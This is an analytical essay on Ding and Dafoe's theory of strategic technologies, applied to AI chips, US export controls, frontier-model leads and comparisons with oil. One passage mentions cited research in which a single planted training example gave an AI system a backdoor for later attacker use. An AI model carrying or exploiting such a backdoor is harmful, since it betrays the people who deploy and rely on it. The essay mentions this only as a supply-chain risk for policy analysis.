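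In an *Asia Policy* roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist David Kang offered a simpler explanation than Ding's, that Japan was never likely to match the American economy because it had far fewer people. Ding replied that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent. Those figures can't use the same measure, because by Ding's own account Japan had about half as many people, which would put its total output nearer 43 percent. The 71 percent figure probably reflects the strong yen of the time. Kang's point about size therefore holds, but it does not explain why computers raised productivity more in the United States.

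Ding concluded that the United States was better placed than China to build the skills needed for AI. Chinese companies lagged in adopting digital technology, even though the country's research spending and its numbers of papers and patents looked impressive. He thinks that American policymakers worry too much about innovations leaking to China and that turning away Chinese students would shrink the American supply of AI engineers.

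In the 2020 draft of *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe suggested a link between the two projects by proposing that good university systems and skilled migrants could themselves count as strategic assets. But in his reply to the reviewers, Ding suggested that decentralized systems of science and technology might be best at developing the right skills, because they can respond faster to changing demand. This is awkward for a theory about what needs attention from a state's top leaders. If he is right, a head of government may help AI spread mainly by funding many colleges and letting them decide what to teach.

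The formula appears to play little part in this later work. *Research*, the publications page on Ding's website, lists an analysis in the Washington Post's Monkey Cage blog that accompanied the 2021 article, but his summaries of his later publications do not mention the three factors. The *Asia Policy* reviewers do not mention them either. Ding and Dafoe have developed their own ideas about general-purpose technologies, but this does not show that other scholars have adopted the test.

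### Spotting the technology in advance

Drezner made a more damaging objection in the roundtable. Historians can see that electricity was a general-purpose technology, but a government has to decide before the effects are visible. Without a way to identify such technologies in advance, he wrote, the difference between them and leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference". If green technology turned out to spread more widely than AI, a country might need different institutions. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen also asked whether anyone can reliably identify these technologies beforehand, and how to recognize effective training institutions before their results are known.

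Ding answered that early measurement is possible even though perfect forecasts are not. The economist Sergio Petralia collects the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many technical classes they fall into. The European Commission has tried something similar with its list of "key enabling technologies". Petralia's count measures how widely inventors are applying a technology, but it doesn't show whether the technology will keep improving or which country will gain.

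The objection has less force for AI than for most candidates, since people already use AI for tasks as different as writing software and designing drugs. But it still applies to the formula, because an official could be confident that AI is a general-purpose technology and have little idea which uses will matter most, just as the people who predicted electric death rays had little idea which uses of electricity would.

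Drezner also doubted that politicians would act on a theory whose benefits take decades to appear. Ding replied that the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a US law that funds chipmaking and research, are the right kind of long-term investment if the government carries them out in full. Beyond that, he said, his job was to explain how technology affects great powers, and acting on that was the job of policymakers.

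### Speed and private money

In their preprint, Ding and Dafoe dated the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and estimated that, if AI followed electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They counted four decades from advances such as the dynamo and the light bulb to the 1920s, when electricity took off in American industry. But the published article dates the dynamo to 1866. Counting from then makes the delay at least 54 years and moves the equivalent date for AI into the 2060s.

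There are good reasons to expect AI to raise productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did. Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that the delay has been getting shorter for newer technologies. Owners had to rebuild factories to get the most from electricity, whereas AI often reaches people through computers and phones they already have. Consumers have taken up chatbots far faster than households took up electric power. AI can also write some of the software that businesses need to use it. Wei and Solingen asked whether AI might be unique in replacing workers quickly and driving its own diffusion.

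The share of firms that have redesigned their work around AI and a lasting rise in output per worker would be better evidence that AI has diffused in Ding and Dafoe's sense than a large number of users. Sales of dynamos, similarly, did not prove that factories had changed. Even so, the forecast of four decades now looks too long for office work that people already do on computers. It is more likely to hold for armed forces, because a commander can resist a new system for years without a competitor putting him out of business.

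The expectation that private investors would spend too little on AI has also held up only partly. Companies have spent enormous sums on AI chips and data centres since 2021, so developers of the leading models seem unlikely to lack money. The infrastructure logic could still hold, because it predicts only that firms will spend less than would be best for the country. But large spillovers do not guarantee a shortfall. Ding and Dafoe cite a study that found semiconductor firms captured most of the spillovers from their research. The hope of dominating a market can even attract too much investment, if several companies pay for nearly the same work.

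Any shortfall in investment is more likely to be in putting AI to use. No AI company can collect the full value of a good engineering course at an ordinary university, or of the lessons that one hospital learns by trial and error and others copy. To test the premise properly, economists would have to compare what a firm earns from adopting AI with what its imitators gain. A national total for AI investment can't settle the matter because it doesn't separate the two.

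Wide use of AI also increases the damage that tampering could do, a risk the three logics don't cover. In the 2020 draft, Ding and Dafoe proposed a "poisoned chalice" logic for cases in which the danger is that a supply is corrupted rather than cut off. They cited research in which a single planted training example gave an AI system a backdoor that an attacker could use later. Having many suppliers protects a country against a cutoff but not necessarily against tampering.

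### Harms that every nation shares

Some of the gravest risks from AI might score close to zero on Ding and Dafoe's formula. If an AI accident would damage all the great powers about equally, importance and externality would be high, but nationalization would be near zero, and so would the product of the three, as with the loss of the ozone layer. This is an inference, since Ding and Dafoe do not apply the formula to AI accidents. A low score also doesn't mean governments should leave the risk alone, just as it doesn't rule out public money for basic medical research.

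The word "strategic" could still mislead an official here, because a treaty to prevent AI accidents would need the attention of heads of government as much as an embargo would. The burden of prevention may also fall unequally, even if the harm from an accident would not. A country that slows its own developers to make an accident less likely bears the delay alone, while its rivals share the added safety and may catch up.

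In their 2020 draft, Ding and Dafoe saw the non-strategic label as a way to help rivals cooperate. If rivals could agree on which technologies offer neither side an advantage, their wider contest over technology would be less likely to block cooperation on those technologies.

Ding has since studied such cooperation in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which examines when the United States shared technology for preventing accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosions. The United States gave basic methods to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s but withheld complex ones from China in the 1990s and later from Pakistan. Ding argues that complex methods are harder to share because scientists must work closely together to pass on practical know-how and trust each other not to extract secrets. American and Russian scientists managed this through an exchange on warhead safety between 1994 and 2007.

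In *Reputation Collectives* (2026), Ding and Dennis Li study nuclear power, civil aviation and chemicals in China. They argue that where one firm's accident damages every firm's reputation, international industry associations can help the weakest members raise their standards. AI companies may have a similar interest in each other's safety. But if sharing the best safety methods would reveal how a leading model works, its maker and its government will have a reason to keep those methods secret, even from a country whose accident could harm them.

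## AI chips and frontier models

Governments now try to directly control AI chips, which train and run models, and frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. Both are easier to assess than AI as a whole because officials can identify the companies that make them and ask what those companies don't consider when making decisions.

### Chips under the three logics

In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe rate chips as strategic from 1980 onward. The cumulative logic applies because only a few firms can afford the factories and research that each new generation requires. In most industries this barrier shrinks as designs become standard and more producers learn to make them, as happened with steel. They note that chips have been an exception. For decades engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, so a newcomer that mastered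 one generation found the leaders already working on the next.

The infrastructure logic applies because better chips improved computers, machine tools and robots, but it is the weakest of the three logics for AI chips today. Tao and Chi (2026) report in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* that Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, doubled its quarterly revenue in the year to November 2026. A company growing that fast has little reason to hold back investment, even if its customers gain more than they pay.

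Ding and Dafoe illustrate the dependency logic with the small group of companies that can make the chips used in military aircraft, radar and civilian communications networks. According to figures they cited in the 2020 draft, Nvidia held 72.8 percent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train models, and AMD held the rest.

Ding and Dafoe reserve the dependency logic for things a country must keep buying, which is why they exclude advanced weapons such as stealth aircraft. Dependence on chips differs from dependence on oil because a chip works for years, while oil must be replaced as it is burned. Under an embargo, a country could keep running its existing data centres but could not add to them, and its chips would age while its rivals bought better ones. The damage therefore depends on how fast chips improve, so the cumulative logic makes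 the dependency worse.

Ding and Dafoe treat dependency mainly as a danger to the importing state. The United States faces that danger because factories in Taiwan make the most advanced chips that American companies design. A government that imposes export controls tries to exploit a rival's dependence, but the rival may find a substitute, as German chemists did when the British blockade cut off Chilean nitrates.

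### Withholding the machines that make chips

In the published article, Ding and Dafoe consider American controls on chipmaking equipment. American firms held about half the world market, so the United States could hurt Chinese chipmakers by refusing to sell to them. But American firms would lose revenue, and European and Japanese competitors could grow stronger by filling the orders instead.

Lost orders matter because equipment makers pay for research out of sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American firm spends 15 percent of its revenue on research and loses $3 billion a year in Chinese orders. At the same percentage, its research budget falls by $450 million. A Japanese firm that wins the orders and spends at the same rate gains $450 million, so the difference between their budgets shifts by $900 million a year. The United States would have used China's dependence but weakened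 its own cumulative advantage.

The United States imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, which made it harder for Japanese and Dutch companies to take the orders American firms had lost.

Company accounts for the first two years show little sign of the shift that Ding and Dafoe feared. Applied Materials, the largest American equipment maker, increased its revenue about 5 percent, from $25.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $27.2 billion in 2024. Revenue at the Dutch company ASML grew by a third, from €21.2 billion to €28.3 billion. But ASML mainly sells lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and it has no American competitor in lithography, so its growth can't have come from customers switching away from American machines of the same kind. Tokyo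 Electron is a better comparison because it competes directly with Applied Materials. Its revenue rose 10 percent in yen between the years ending in March 2023 and March 2025, but hardly changed in dollars because the yen fell.

Applied Materials also became more reliant on China, which accounted for 28 percent of its sales in 2022 and 37 percent in 2024. Chinese chipmakers were buying many machines for older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly left alone. Because American firms still had plenty to sell under this embargo, the accounts don't show that a stricter one would be cheap. They also don't cover China's own equipment makers, which may end up gaining more from the controls than European or Japanese firms do.

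### Four suppliers and half the market

In their 2020 draft, Ding and Dafoe include a rule of thumb for dependence from the scholar Theodore Moran, which they left out of the published article. Under this "4/50" rule, a country should worry if four companies or four countries supply more than half the market for a key system. They present the rule as a measure of oligopoly strength. The more widely supply is spread, the harder it is for a few sellers to withhold it.

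The rule is strict. If all suppliers were the same size, a market would need at least eight of them to pass, since four out of seven would hold 57 percent. The supply of AI chips fails by a wide margin. Estimates from 2025 give a single company most of the market at each of three stages:

| Stage | Largest supplier | Approximate share | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, needed for the most advanced chips | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
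| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | TSMC | 90% | Taiwan |
| Design of GPUs for data centres | Nvidia | 90% | United States |

Nvidia's share depends on how analysts define the market, just as the American high-tech trade balance depended on what they counted as high-tech. Google designs its own AI chips, which are not GPUs, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips is lower than its share of GPUs. But even with Google included, the market wouldn't come close to passing the rule, because the rule combines the shares of the four largest suppliers.

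A bigger drawback is that the rule gives the same answer for very different dangers. A market fails whether four friendly countries hold 55 percent of it or a single hostile country holds all of it. The rule also ignores how long a buyer would need to find a replacement, which was the difficulty when the last American maker of missile-grade rayon nearly closed. The answer also depends on which country applies the rule, since Nvidia's dominance is a foreign dependency for China but not for the United States, while TSMC's is one for both.

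Ding and Dafoe concluded from Moran's work that heavy dependence on many foreign suppliers may be safer than moderate dependence on a few. By that standard, if a new chip factory in the United States still needed machines from the same single supplier, it would help the country less than the drop in chip imports would suggest.

### American chip policy in 2025 and 2026

American officials have acted on different logics at different times. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), a brief from the European Union's security think tank, EUISS, describes the restrictions built up between 2017 and summer 2025 as mainly an attempt to keep China from leading in AI and other emerging technologies. Its phrase for this aim, "as large a lead as possible", fits the cumulative logic.

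In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within earlier limits. In July it said the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". This is the dependency logic from the seller's side, since Chinese companies that rely on American chips have less reason to buy from Chinese makers, and the United States could still cut them off later. Security experts and former officials from the first Trump administration protested in a letter to Lutnick, calling the decision "a strategic misstep" (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2025).

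President Trump went further in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Bartnick (2025) argued against the plan in *The Nvidia Chip Deal Is a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen*. The administration relaxed its restrictions in early 2026, but Modern Diplomacy's *The Weaponisation of Supply Chains* reports that no Nvidia chips had arrived in China by mid-May. This was partly because China had built up its own production and favoured domestic makers such as Huawei. Lutnick's plan required China to buy the chips, but the Chinese government had evidently analysed its dependence in the same way.

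In November 2026 the United States tightened its policy again, with a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips that they rent in other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

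Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on how many calculations a chip does per second and how many bits each number has. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The rule therefore covers projects far smaller than a frontier training run.

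Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The restriction on remote access doesn't cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers less dangerous. American officials failed to make this kind of distinction in 1986, when they limited imports of all sorts of machine tools.

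The rule also literally fits Ding and Dafoe's description of a strategic asset. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. This shows that chips are getting attention from the top of the government, but not that the attention led to the right decision.

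Renting chips presents the same trade-off as selling them, but more sharply. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can train a better model today, but it never owns the hardware, and the United States could end the arrangement in a crisis. If American officials restrict rentals now, they slow Chinese developers but give up some of that future leverage. This makes sense if they expect the next few years to be decisive. If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, they may have used their leverage too early.

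### The comparison with oil

Ding and Dafoe's subtitle pairs oil with AI, and others have since taken the comparison further. Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, argue that oil is a better guide to chips and AI than nuclear technology, the more common comparison. Private companies dominate oil and AI, governments compete over both, and both depend on vulnerable supply chains. Russell and McGravey recommend domestic rules to keep supply reliable, norms for the ethical use of AI, and international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips. Their abstract does not mention Ding and Dafoe.

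*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares computing power with both oil and steelmaking capacity because it is scarce, concentrated, useful and controllable. Controllability is a sensible addition because Ding and Dafoe's formula can identify an asset that matters to the state but has no term for whether the state can do anything about it.

The main objection to the comparison with oil is that chip supply is far more concentrated and much harder to copy. The four largest oil producers, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Canada, pump roughly half the world's oil, which puts oil close to the threshold of the 4/50 rule. EUV machines have only one supplier, ASML. Seven companies dominated the world oil trade in the 1950s, but a country with oil in the ground could hire engineers and buy drilling equipment. To copy the supply chain for advanced chips,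 a country has to reproduce decades of practical knowledge held by ASML, its suppliers and its customers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced working chips.

This difference affects policy. Russell and McGravey's proposed international bodies would oversee raw materials, as an oil regime might, although the tightest bottlenecks for AI chips are in machines and manufacturing. The difference also means that export controls on chips can work for longer than an oil embargo. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* originally played down chip policy, partly because new factories take so long to build. After readers objected, its author conceded that export controls on chips probably would matter, though not policies to increase production. A ban on selling chips can affect a rival's models within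 a year or two, while TSMC took more than four years from announcing its first Arizona factory to making chips there in volume.

### How long a lead in models lasts

Ding and Dafoe published their article more than a year before ChatGPT appeared and did not score frontier models, so applying their test to these models extends the theory. The models' importance is easy to establish. An externality is also plausible, because a company that releases a model gains customers but doesn't bear the whole loss if a rival state uses the model for cyberattacks or learns to copy it. Nationalization is harder to establish and depends largely on how long the leader stays ahead.

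The best evidence for a lasting lead comes from the use of AI to develop AI. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If the company with the best model uses it to help build the next one, and keeps it from competitors, a small lead could grow, which would be a very strong form of the cumulative logic.

A company can speed up its research without pulling away from its rivals. Suppose a leader is six units of capability ahead of a rival and both improve by one unit a month, so the rival is six months behind. If AI doubles the pace of both, the gap is still six units, but the rival now covers it in three months. The lead lasts longer only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. To find out whether that is happening, evaluators would need internal data from several companies, including Chinese ones.

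There is also good evidence that capabilities spread. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling quickly. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the best public American ones.

Falling costs mostly show how quickly others can afford what the leader could do last year, not whether they can match what it can do now. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. How much this lead matters depends on the use. A hospital that wants help with paperwork loses little by using a six-month-old model, but a military that wants to find flaws in an enemy's software before the enemy repairs them could lose a great deal. Frontier models therefore deserve a high score on nationalization for a few uses where being first is valuable,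 and a much lower one for most of the economy.

Part of any lead in models comes from chips. If an American company is ahead because it has more chips, an official who scores chips and models separately counts the same advantage twice. A cheap training method that worked on older hardware would reduce the strategic level of both chips and models.

### Controls on models

In June 2026 US export controls forced Anthropic to briefly withdraw two models. The cumulative logic explains this poorly, because a brief withdrawal can add little to a lead and also deprives domestic customers of the models. The infrastructure logic would favor releasing models widely at home. A short delay makes more sense if officials wanted time to check whether the models were dangerous, for example because they could help with cyberattacks. That would be a good reason to act, but it doesn't fit any of Ding and Dafoe's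 three logics. The closest idea in their work is the draft's "poisoned chalice", though that mainly concerned tampered parts and data.

American policy on models is also less settled than policy on chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have placed export controls on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration never enforced it. As Morrison Foerster explains, the November 2026 rule formally removed the classification for model weights while tightening access to the chips that produce them. On paper at least, officials now treat chips as the better point of control. That is reasonable, since customs officers can stop a shipment of servers but not someone copying a file.

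China has so far acted most clearly on the dependency logic, by favouring its own chipmakers even when American chips were available. It may also start to guard its AI companies. Modern Diplomacy reports that China stopped Meta from buying Manus, an AI company founded by Chinese entrepreneurs. The decision kept a company and its engineers out of American ownership, which is different from restricting a model, but it suggests that Chinese officials think domestic firms have knowledge worth keeping.

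A Chinese ban on releasing open-weight models would be a much bigger change. Open release helps a country that is behind, because its models win users abroad and outside developers improve them for free. It becomes less attractive as the country catches up and has more to give away. If China did restrict its best models, the most likely explanations would be that its officials had come to believe in a lasting lead or to worry about misuse. Outsiders could tell which by looking at domestic access, since a government protecting a lead would keep the models available to its own companies, while one worried about misuse would restrict them at home too.
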